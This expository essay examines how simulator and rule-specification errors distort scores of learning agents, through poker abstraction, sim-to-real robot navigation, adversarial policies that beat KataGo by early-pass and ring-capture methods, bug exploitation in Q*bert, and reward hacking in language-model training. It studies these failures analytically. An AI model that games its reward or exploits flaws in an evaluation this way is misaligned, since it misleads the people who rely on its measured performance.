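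*E*(*r*) = *A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶

The first term is repulsion and the second is attraction. They balance correctly at ordinary distances, but as *r* approaches zero, the repulsion never rises above *A* while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. Nobody using the formula for atoms in a crystal would notice the error. The carbon team's model may have failed in some other way. The physicists patched it to forbid overlapping atoms, and the next search found low energies that broke a different physical law.

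### Simplified poker

Modelling shortcuts can mislead even when the target is a fully known set of rules. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, and in 2009 the best programs could solve games with about 10¹² states. Poker researchers therefore built a smaller game that treated similar hands as the same hand, solved it, and used the resulting strategy in the real game. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) still uses this approach for games too large to solve exactly.

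Researchers usually measure such a strategy by its exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knew the strategy could gain from its departures from perfect play. A perfect strategy's exploitability is zero. They had generally assumed that a more detailed simplification, being closer to the real game, would yield a less exploitable strategy.

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested simplified versions of Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards (two kings, two queens and two jacks) that is small enough to solve exactly. In one version, neither player could tell whether their private card was a jack or a queen. The resulting strategy could lose up to 272 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the real game. In a more detailed but still simplified version, both players could distinguish all three ranks, and the resulting strategy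 could lose up to 360 thousandths.

A strategy computed with full information for its own side, but against a simulated opponent that could distinguish the three ranks and saw the shared card only crudely, could lose 491. A strategy that ignored its own private card until the shared card appeared, but was computed against a simulated opponent with full information, could lose only 219.

A much smaller game from the same paper shows how this can happen. One player chooses A or B, the other chooses *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, and the table gives the first player's winnings.

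| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the first player chooses B with probability *p*. The average winnings are then 7 against *a*, 2 + 8*p* against *b*, 8 − 3*p* against *c* and 6*p* against *d*. The player wants the *p* that maximises the lowest of these four averages. In the full game this is where 8 − 3*p* equals 6*p*, at *p* = 8/9, which guarantees an average of at least 5.33.

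If the game is simplified so that the opponent has only *a* and *b*, any *p* from 5/8 to 1 guarantees 7. In the full game, those strategies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33, depending on which one the solver returns. Restoring *c* makes the simplification finer, and the best choice is now *p* = 6/11, where 2 + 8*p* equals 8 − 3*p*. This guarantees 6.36 in the simplified game, but in the full game the opponent answers with *d* and the player gets 3.27, which is worse than any solution of the coarser game guarantees.

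This happens because *c* punishes B while *d* punishes A. With both missing, the player has no reason to avoid B. Restoring only *c* makes B look risky and pushes the player towards A, because the reply that punishes A is still missing. Giving the player more options can also weaken the strategy. If the player can choose only B and the opponent only *c*, the resulting strategy guarantees 5 in the full game. If the player can also choose A, which wins 8 against *c*, the solver switches to A and the guarantee drops to 0.

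Waugh and colleagues proved that refining the player's side never hurts if the simulated opponent has the full game, but that version is usually infeasible to solve for a large game, as *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) also notes. It is less clear how often refinement hurts in practice. Waugh and colleagues expected this to be common in larger poker games, whereas the 2025 paper calls it rare, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) predicts that finer versions will typically do better, with exceptions. In the early computer poker competitions, the team that solved the largest simplified game usually won. Adding detail is therefore reasonable, but only a test in the full game, or against an opponent free to use all of it, can confirm that the detail helped.

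### Moving a policy to another engine

An easy way to test whether a policy depends on one engine's shortcuts is to run it in an engine with different ones. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, did this for several standard control tasks, with 100 random seeds for each combination. The table gives average scores, out of a maximum of 200, for one task, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The agents were trained with PPO, a common algorithm. The version of the task from OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments, uses hand-written equations instead of a physics engine.

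| Trained in | Score in Bullet | Score in OpenAI Gym | Score in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| OpenAI Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

Agents that were nearly perfect in the simulator they trained in mostly failed in the others. A pole on a cart involves no collisions, and a short set of equations describes it completely, so correct engines with the same masses, lengths and forces should almost agree. The size of the failures suggests that the three versions of the task differed in these settings, which can't be inferred from an engine's name.

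Transfer could also work in only one direction. On a similar task, agents trained in MuJoCo with either of two algorithms kept more than half their score in Bullet, while agents trained in Bullet scored between 2 and 3 in MuJoCo. With a third algorithm, agents trained in MuJoCo averaged 17 in MuJoCo and 105 in Bullet, presumably because the Bullet version was easier. The experimenters had not tuned the algorithms, so better-trained agents might have transferred differently.

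If an agent's score drops when it moves to a different simulator, the result depends on the choice of simulator, but the drop doesn't show which one is wrong. The two simulators may also share a shortcut, so a steady score doesn't prove that both are accurate. Anyone who cares about physical robots eventually has to compare the simulator with a real robot.

### Does the better simulated robot win in reality?

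*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared how agents navigated a real room and a simulated copy of it. The researchers scanned a laboratory room into Habitat, a simulator that had hosted a public competition that year, and gave nine trained agents the same routes in both. The agents made 810 runs, and the half in the real room took more than 40 hours.

Under settings close to the competition's, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. This measure is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when the scores have no linear relationship. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents changed order between simulation and reality.

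Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions with walls. When a simulated agent hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as game engines commonly do to make control smoother for human players. The real robot stopped on contact. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line cut through the wall. Agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to exploit this, and their recorded paths were shorter than any real route.

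The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. Agreement was best with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. It is surprising that zero error worked best, because real robots move imprecisely and the error model came from measurements of them. As in the poker games, a detail added for realism made the results less informative.

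These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The team chose the settings using the same nine agents it then used to report the improvement, and nine agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A rough 95 per cent interval around 0.844 runs from 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues' figures are also milder than their claim that wall-sliding policies fail disastrously on a real robot. The three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real path score, against 0.55 for the six trained without it, though the six had also trained with movement errors. Sliding clearly did make the comparison between agents unreliable, and at least one later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), switched it off for that reason.

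This way of judging simulators has since become common, and the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) includes the correlation among its standard measures. A high correlation supports choosing one robot over another, but it does not show how often the chosen robot will succeed in reality. If every robot succeeded exactly half as often in simulation as in reality, the correlation would still be 1.

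Recent work applies the measure to robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a real scene from a few minutes of video and reports an average correlation of 0.9 with real performance. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 across three tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for success in general manipulation, but 0.84 for total scores once precision tasks are included. In one of its tasks, a robot that always succeeded in reality succeeded 80 per cent of the time in simulation. When the robot put the simulated glasses down badly, their legs could fold, and it could not cope with folded glasses.

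Each of those teams was testing its own simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three existing ones, using five policies on nine tabletop tasks while varying the lighting, layout, wording or objects. It finds lower correlations between simulated and real performance, averaging 0.785 for REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER. The correlations between simulated and real rankings of the policies were 0.70, 0.575 and 0.40 respectively. VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking exactly when the wording of the instructions changed, but it placed the policy that did best in reality fourth out of five when the lighting and appearance of the scene changed.

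The paper attributes these differences mainly to the fidelity of the simulators. It swaps a banana for five other objects within REALM and finds that the order of the policies does not change. Mismatched objects are therefore a less likely explanation, but the simulators also differ in engine, graphics and control, and the swap does not separate the effects of these. The real rankings are uncertain too. Each uses about 45 trials per policy, so a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about seven points. With only five policies, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

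Ranking two robot policies in the wrong order matters little if they are almost equally good. Jain and colleagues therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these gaps. In REALM the average was 0.030, or about three percentage points of success. A little extra training on simulated examples halved it and raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because policies trained on real images had been doing worse on unfamiliar graphics. Too much such training can have the opposite effect, because the policies start to memorise particular movements.

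### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

Habitat's sliding agents had done well at the task as Habitat defined it, so their scores misled only people who wanted to know about real robots. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that reinforcement-learning papers often leave it unclear whether the researchers are solving a simulator or using one. Researchers who are solving a simulator want the best possible result in it, such as the strongest Go player or the best controller for a simulated water plant. Those who are using one treat it as a proxy for a setting where an agent must learn while it operates, in one world, and its mistakes have consequences.

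Whether the goal is to solve the simulator or to study learning in the real system it represents determines what an agent may fairly do. Someone solving a simulator can run a thousand copies at once, return to any earlier state or repeat a move to see what else might happen, but an agent learning in a real water plant can do none of this. Even if the simulator has no errors, results from a method that relies on these abilities will not carry over to the plant.

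The paper illustrates this with small experiments. One trained PQN, a learning algorithm known for its speed, on a miniature version of the Atari game *Asterix*. PQN learned quickly with 128 parallel copies of the game but much more slowly with one. Under its default settings, it also scored lower with one copy, until the researchers gave it more experience before each update. A practitioner who chose PQN for its published speed would lose most of that speed in a real plant, which can't be run in parallel copies.

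Another experiment used *Mountain Car*, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. For the first two million steps only, the researchers periodically restarted the car at random positions near the goal, which is not usually possible. This agent ended with a better policy than one trained normally, even when both started from the usual place. The restart positions ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, but in the standard version of the task the goal is at 0.5 and the track ends at 0.6. Some restarts were therefore beyond the end of the track, though this does not affect the later comparison from ordinary starts.

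The way researchers report scores can also favour solving the simulator over learning in a real plant. In a long training run with PPO, the agent's performance rose and then collapsed. Someone solving the simulator would keep a saved copy of the best policy, but a plant operator would have had to run the plant through the collapse. Researchers also commonly pause training and test the agent without its random exploratory moves. Vandergrift and colleagues found that this gave higher scores than the agent earned while learning, although the gap was modest in their two examples. It could be much larger where one exploratory mistake is expensive.

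Their argument about tuning is a thought exercise, not an experiment. Rainbow, a well-known learning algorithm, has 25 adjustable settings. Researchers typically try many values, restart the simulator each time, discard the failures and report a run with the best values. In deployment, each failed trial would have been run on a real plant. Because the reported run leaves out these failures, the comparison would underrate a rival algorithm that needs no tuning.

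One objection they consider is that readers can tell a paper's purpose from its context. They answer with Dreamer, an agent that learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* and whose purpose is harder to tell. Dreamer builds its own model of the game's world, an odd choice if the aim were only to solve *Minecraft* and the agent could plan with the game itself. Its developers also suggested that this ability could help robots learn in the real world. But Dreamer trained on 64 copies of the game at once, which suggests that the aim was to solve the game.

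Their rules would be too strict for training a policy in simulation and then installing it on a robot, a third use that they deliberately set aside. A company doing this can use as many copies and restarts as it likes, because the robot receives only the finished policy. But the company does depend on the kind of agreement that Kadian and colleagues measured, and has to check it again whenever a new policy behaves in ways the earlier ones did not.

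## Can a game program misstate the rules of its own game?

In some games, people leave part of the rules to agreement between the players, and a program needs a rule for that part too. A game program may therefore need checking against the game as people play it, much as roboticists can check a simulated robot against a real one, even though a program can apply the rules of a board game or video game exactly.

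### Scoring stones that are already lost

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, under area scoring, each player counts the points their stones occupy or surround. People rarely finish every capture. Once both players have passed, they agree which stones are dead, meaning the opponent could capture them at will, and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

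A program can't easily copy the step where players agree which stones are dead and remove them, because recognising dead stones takes skill at Go. John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote ten short rules that avoid this step, which Tromp published in *The game of Go*. Two consecutive passes end the game. A player scores one point for each of their stones on the board, plus one for each empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to that player's stones. Removing dead stones by agreement appears only in the comments on the rules, as an optional shortcut.

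The difference can change who wins. Suppose Black holds 80 points in a corner, while White has 50 stones enclosing the rest of the board, which contains 221 empty points and ten dead black stones. Human players would remove the dead stones and count 281 points for White and 80 for Black. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, if the 221 empty points form one connected area, they reach stones of both colours and count for neither player. White gets 50 points and Black gets 90, so Black wins even after White receives the usual bonus of about seven points for moving second.

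White could avoid this by capturing the ten stones before passing, which takes time but doesn't lower White's score under area scoring. If both players continue until there is nothing left to capture, the Tromp–Taylor result matches the result under Chinese rules. Developers of Go programs knew that the two results could differ. *SAI* (2019), which describes a program for a smaller Go board, warns that the score after an early double pass is "typically not correct". In the program's training games, the losing side usually resigned, because playing every game to the end would have taken too long.

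### The early pass

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers set out to beat it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tries sequences of moves before the program chooses one. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

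In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies. Its training used 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

FAR AI's *Pass attack* describes how the adversary takes a corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo estimates that it is well ahead and passes without capturing them. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. It wins because its corner is worth more than KataGo's stones alone. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, but it loses to human amateurs.

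Many Go players were unimpressed. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), David Wu, KataGo's main developer, accepted the result as valid but wrote that it "doesn't apply to any rules humans use" and had little practical interest for players. Another member joked that KataGo had passed with a huge lead and lost because the game was Gomoku, where five in a row wins.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and that they had configured it to use. The network receives the current rules as an input, as Wu explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo had trained on the test's version of the Tromp–Taylor rules at least as often as on any other set. Wu estimated that this version made up between a few per cent and 20 per cent of the training data, depending on which minor differences are ignored. The team had also switched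 off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. KataGo had not been trained or configured to play Gomoku.

That version of the rules does remove some dead stones automatically, but only inside areas with secure walls. The official rules document for KataGo (2021) defines a group of stones as pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even when its owner passed every turn. KataGo's walls in the lost games did not meet this standard, so the adversary's stones stayed on the board.

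The effect of search is the best evidence in this dispute. When KataGo's search reaches a position after two passes, it takes the result from the scoring rule instead of the network's estimate. Even a little search nearly defeats the attack. Further search would not have stopped KataGo from passing if it had been playing by human rules. At eight visits per move, the adversary won 88 per cent of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly and only 15 per cent when it used a prediction that took less computation. FAR AI puts the limit of the attack at around eight visits. The code therefore contained the right rule for the test, and the network had misjudged positions under it.

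The simulator followed its specification, and KataGo's network had a real weakness under that specification. But the specification differs from Go as people play it, so the 99.9 per cent win rate doesn't show that anyone could beat KataGo this way at a Go club.

### Repairing the rule

Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But passing is sometimes the best move, as in a standoff called a seki, where whoever plays first loses their stones. In one such position, ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play, lost its stones and was beaten by 25.5 points.

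Another remedy is to write the missing human step into the rules. KataGo has an option that imitates Japanese rules. With this option, two passes lead to two clean-up phases instead of ending the game, and players can then capture dead stones without losing points for the moves this takes. The early pass would presumably be harmless under this option, since KataGo would get another chance to capture.

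Until about the start of 2021, even this careful version departed from Japanese rules on a capturing pattern called double ko death. After the code was corrected, networks trained under the old rules could still misjudge the pattern in the new program. The rules document also lists a few rare positions where a difference remains. Mathematicians face a similar problem when they translate a theorem for a proof checker, which can check a proof perfectly even if the translated statement is wrong.

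### A loss under any rules

After blocking the early pass, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games against the ordinary version at ten million visits. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online under standard conditions. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

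Changing the scoring rule would not help KataGo here, because the adversary really captures the stones, and every version of Go removes captured stones from the board. The environment is correct and the agent plays badly. Wu suggested in the forum thread that the network learns to assess a group's safety by something like walking along it in every direction and counting the empty points beside it. On a ring, the walk would never reach an end, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and rate the group as safe. This method works in nearly all ordinary games, so training is unlikely to replace it.

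The cyclic weakness has also been harder to remove. From December 2022, Wu started a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that the retrained networks beat the original adversary but lost again once the team had trained that adversary further. Wang and colleagues found that the updated adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a network from May 2024 that had received more than twice as much of this training. A new adversary beat it in 56 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits.

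### A board with no edges

The rules of a game can also assume unlimited memory, which no computer has. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. As Lehman and colleagues recount, most programs used conventional search, but one was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm. Its output could express very large coordinates, and selection favoured networks that opened with a move extremely far from the centre. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

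If a move is one million squares from the centre both horizontally and vertically, a program that stores every square in between needs a trillion entries, or about a terabyte at one byte each. A program that stored only the occupied squares would need to add just one pair of coordinates.

The distant move is legal on an infinite board, so the evolved player did win the tournament's matches under its rules. The forfeits are weak evidence of its skill at lining up five marks, though, because its opponents never got to finish a game. Their programs could represent only a small part of the infinite board the rules called for. Other games depend on the host machine by design. The dungeon game *NetHack*, for example, reads the system clock and changes some of its behaviour on certain dates.

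### Q\*bert and the faithful copy

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, a small creature hops around a pyramid of cubes, avoiding enemies, and completes the level by changing the colour of every cube. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter used the game to test a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. In each round, the method made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, had each play one game, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

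Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the method learned to exploit. In the first, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. The game awards points for killing the enemy but doesn't deduct a life, so the player can repeat the trick until time runs out. The second bug was new. If the player completes the first level in a particular way, the game doesn't move on to the second. The cubes blink, and the player collects a huge number of points by hopping about, apparently aimlessly. The score reached nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

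The bug did not appear every time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks for the full time and had each play 30 games, which differed in a short random wait at the start. The networks' average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The first network's scores had a standard deviation of 433,050, about what one would expect if it scored around a million in a quarter of its games and very little in the rest. Therefore, probably few, if any, of its games ended with a score near the average of 263,242.

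Lehman and colleagues give no cause for the second bug. The original developers of *Q\*bert* did not know of it, but they had worked on a different version of the game. If the emulator (the program that imitates the Atari console) introduced the bug, then the bug is a simulator error, like the altered last life in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the bug was in the Atari cartridge, the emulator reproduced it correctly, and removing it would make the emulator less faithful to the original.

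Whether a faithfully copied bug makes the score misleading depends on the claim:

| Claim | Does the bug undermine it? |
|---|---|
| This method finds more points in the Atari program than other methods do | No, because the bug is part of the program |
| This agent plays *Q\*bert* better than people do | Yes, unless the people also knew the bug and could use it |
| This agent is good at the game the designers intended | Yes, because completing a level should lead to the next one |

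The result reasonably supports the first claim, and finding a bug that players had missed for decades is some evidence of a good search. But a comparison based on one lucky network would be weak, because the other two networks trained with the same method scored much lower.

### Making Atari games easier

Even without a bug, an agent may score well but lack the skill that its score suggests. In *Pong*, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Earlier research found agents that did this. Their scores were correct but didn't prove that they watched the ball.

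Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such dependence across many games. They could not edit the games' proprietary code, so they changed values in the emulated console's memory during play. In their version of *Pong*, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stop. In *Kangaroo*, the monkeys and their coconuts disappear. One version of *Space Invaders* moves the player's shields sideways by as little as one pixel.

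Most of these changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, so a harder task is unlikely to explain a drop in score. The team tested agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 games and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is expert human play. The average scores of six standard agents, which learn from the screen image, fell by between 0.5 and 1.4. The average for IMPALA, which has a more elaborate network, fell least and stayed above the expert level.

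For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, usually sharply. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist* and more clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the altered version had a different maze. IMPALA's score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents did worse.

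Some agents received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the raw image. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most still performed much worse when the game's behaviour changed. The most robust type, which makes decisions with a tree of explicit rules, lost less than 30 per cent of its performance on nine of the 15 games.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between people and agents. The team chose the 15 altered games partly because most agents did badly on them and it expected people to cope. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Some games had as few as eight human players. The paper's title is also too broad for the experiment, since the agents were mostly small networks trained on a single game, not the general-purpose models that now lead the field.

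The narrower finding is still convincing. A *Freeway* agent that struggles when the traffic stops has not learned to cross a road in the way most people would assume from its score. It never had to, because the cars always moved during training. Its original score still correctly measures how well it plays the original program.

Changing the game's memory adds almost no computing time, so researchers can easily check a broader claim by testing an agent on a few altered versions. But Delfosse and colleagues warn that the altered games could lose their value if they become a popular benchmark, because agents may overfit to those particular changes.

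## Why do learning agents find errors that designers miss?

Designers usually test a game by playing it, and they mostly encounter ordinary situations. Suppose a fault that gives extra points occurs by chance in one game in ten thousand. A designer who plays a hundred games has about a one per cent chance of seeing it. An agent that trains for a million games would encounter it about a hundred times even if it learned nothing.

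Training also makes the fault come up more often once an agent gains from it. An evolutionary search might run 1,000 programs, keep the best 50 after each round and make 20 copies of each. If one program uses the fault and outscores the rest, 20 programs use it after one round, 400 after two and all 1,000 after three. Reinforcement learning is more gradual but has the same feedback. Each time the agent gains from the fault, the actions that led there become more likely, so the next encounter comes sooner.

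Researchers who train language models call this reward hacking, a term that covers exploiting badly chosen objectives as well as simulator errors. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts show it. In the paper's experiments, choosing different training tasks delayed the onset and improved honest performance, so how quickly reward hacking becomes common depends on more than the fault being exploited.

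Training leads an agent towards simulator errors that raise its score and away from errors that lower it. As a result, the two kinds of error don't cancel out in the agent's final score, although they might in a designer's tests.

### How far apart can the simulated and real scores be?

In 2002 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published a result now known as the simulation lemma, which limits how much a simulator's errors can distort a policy's average score. Ahmed and Khalil prove a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, which they needed for their simulated city:

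|*J*(π) − *Ĵ*(π)| ≤ *R* × Σ E[ε(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], summed over steps *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent's policy |
| *J*(π), *Ĵ*(π) | The policy's average score in the real environment and in the simulator |
| *R* | The highest possible score, where the lowest is 0 |
| *H* | The number of steps in one run |
| *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ | Everything that has happened before step *t*, and the action the agent then takes |
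| ε(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | The one-step error: the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any next event |
| E | The average over the runs that this policy produces in the real environment |

The proof compares a real run and a simulated run that start from the same position. While their histories match, the policy has the same information in both, so it can take the same action in both. The next events are then drawn jointly so that they agree as often as possible, which is called a maximal coupling. For example, if an event has a real probability of 0.5 and a simulated probability of 0.6, one random number between 0 and 1 can determine the outcome in both runs. If the number is below 0.5, the event happens in both runs, and if it is above 0.6, the event happens in neither. If the number is between 0.5 and 0.6, the event happens only in the simulated run, so the runs diverge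 with probability 0.1, which is exactly ε.

In the worst case, one run scores *R* and the other scores 0 after they diverge. The average scores can therefore differ by at most *R* times the probability that the runs ever diverge. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of diverging at each step, which is the sum in the lemma. Swapping the two environments gives an equally valid bound that averages over simulated runs. Simulated runs are easier to collect, but measuring ε still requires knowledge of the real environment.

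Suppose a task has 50 steps and is scored from 0 to 1. If the simulator's error is 0.001 at every step, the simulated and real scores differ by at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, so a policy that scores 0.70 in the simulator would score between 0.65 and 0.75 in reality. If the error is 0.02 at every step, the bound is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which is useless because the scores can't differ by more than 1 anyway. Using the exact chance that the simulated and real runs diverge, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, lowers the bound only to about 0.64. A developer who checked the simulator one step at a time might still consider a 2% error acceptable.

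The true gap can be much smaller than the bound, since two runs that diverge may still end with similar scores. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors in their own simulator, so we cannot use their bound to calculate how wrong its scores might be. The bound does show that what matters is the size of the errors in the situations a particular policy reaches.

### The same simulator with a different policy

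Imagine a warehouse robot that has 50 moves to deliver a parcel and scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its simulator is exact except at one corner of one shelf. If the simulated robot pushes against that corner, it passes through the shelf and lands at the delivery point. A real robot would crush the parcel and end the run.

Early in training, the robot reaches the corner and pushes by accident in five per cent of runs. The error is 1 on that push and 0 on every other move, so the expected errors in a run add up to 0.05, an average of 0.001 per move over 50 moves. The simulated score is therefore at most 0.05 too high. After more training, the robot drives straight to the corner and pushes in every run, so its simulated score is 1 and its real score is 0.

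The simulator has not changed. The lemma still holds, because the expected errors for the new policy add up to 1, but the 0.05 limit applied only to the old policy. A team that measured the simulator's accuracy on early runs and relied on that figure after training would be wrong by the whole range of the score.

Coverage therefore depends on both the simulator and the policy. Ahmed and Khalil compare it to concentrability, a condition from batch reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Roughly, the condition requires that no policy under consideration visits any situation more than *C* times as often as that situation appears in the data. The average error under any of those policies is then at most *C* times the average error on the data. The trained warehouse robot pushes the corner 20 times as often as the early one did, so *C* is at least 20,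 and a bound of 0.05 on the average error rises to at least 1. Ahmed and Khalil conclude that a simulator used for training would need new real-world observations as the policy changes.

One way around this is to require accuracy everywhere. *CyberWorld* (2026), which trains agents to defend computer networks, uses a form of the lemma in which ε is an upper limit on the error in every situation. It applies to tasks without a fixed end, where a reward *t* steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value and γ is slightly below 1. If no single step can earn more than *r*, the gap for every policy is at most

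2γ*r*ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.98 and *r* = 0.02, the highest possible total is again 1, and the bound is 98ε. If the error is 0.001 everywhere, the bound is about 0.1, whatever the agent does. But a fault in one small part of the simulator raises ε to 1 and the bound to 98, even if no policy ever goes near that part.

A small uniform bound on simulator error also limits how much real performance is lost by choosing the policy with the highest simulated score. Suppose every policy's simulated and real scores differ by at most 0.05. The best policy might score 0.80 in reality and 0.75 in the simulator, while a rival scores 0.70 in reality and 0.75 in the simulator. Because the two tie in the simulator, we could choose the rival and lose 0.10 in real score. The loss can't be larger, because the best policy's simulated score is at most 0.05 too low and the chosen policy's is at most 0.05 too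 high.

The worst policy for a given simulator is one that seeks out the simulator's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) formalizes this with an agent whose reward at each step is the simulator's error at that step. It proves that the gap between any policy's real and simulated scores is at most a constant times the total reward the best such agent would collect. Finding a simulator's weakest points is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem. An ordinary agent is rewarded for points rather than errors, so training draws it only to errors that raise its score. In the warehouse example, the robot ends up in the same corner that an error-seeking agent would find.

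### Picking the apparent winner

Simulator errors can mislead a team even if it only compares finished policies and does no further training. Suppose the team tests 100 policies that are equally good in reality, and each policy's simulator score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The team picks the policy with the highest score, which is the one with the largest upward error. On average, that policy is overrated by about 2.5 points. With 1,000 policies the figure is about 3.2, and with a million it is about 4.9.

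*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where managers rank projects by estimated value and choose the highest. If three options are equally good and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's true value is on average 0.85 below its estimate. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one.

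Smith and Winkler's figures for unequal options were wrong because of an error in their simulation model. They published a correction in 2007 after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the mistake. The table gives some results for three options whose true values are increasingly far apart.

| Separation between true values | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
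|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The first set of figures probably came from comparing the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, since that comparison gives the same figures. The correct comparison is with the true value of the chosen option, which is sometimes worse. At a separation of 1, the mistake made the curse look less than half as severe as it is.

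Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true quality of the 100 policies varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the simulator's errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best correction keeps four-fifths of each policy's apparent lead over the average. The top-scoring policy appears to be about 5.6 points above average, but its true lead is about 4.5 points.

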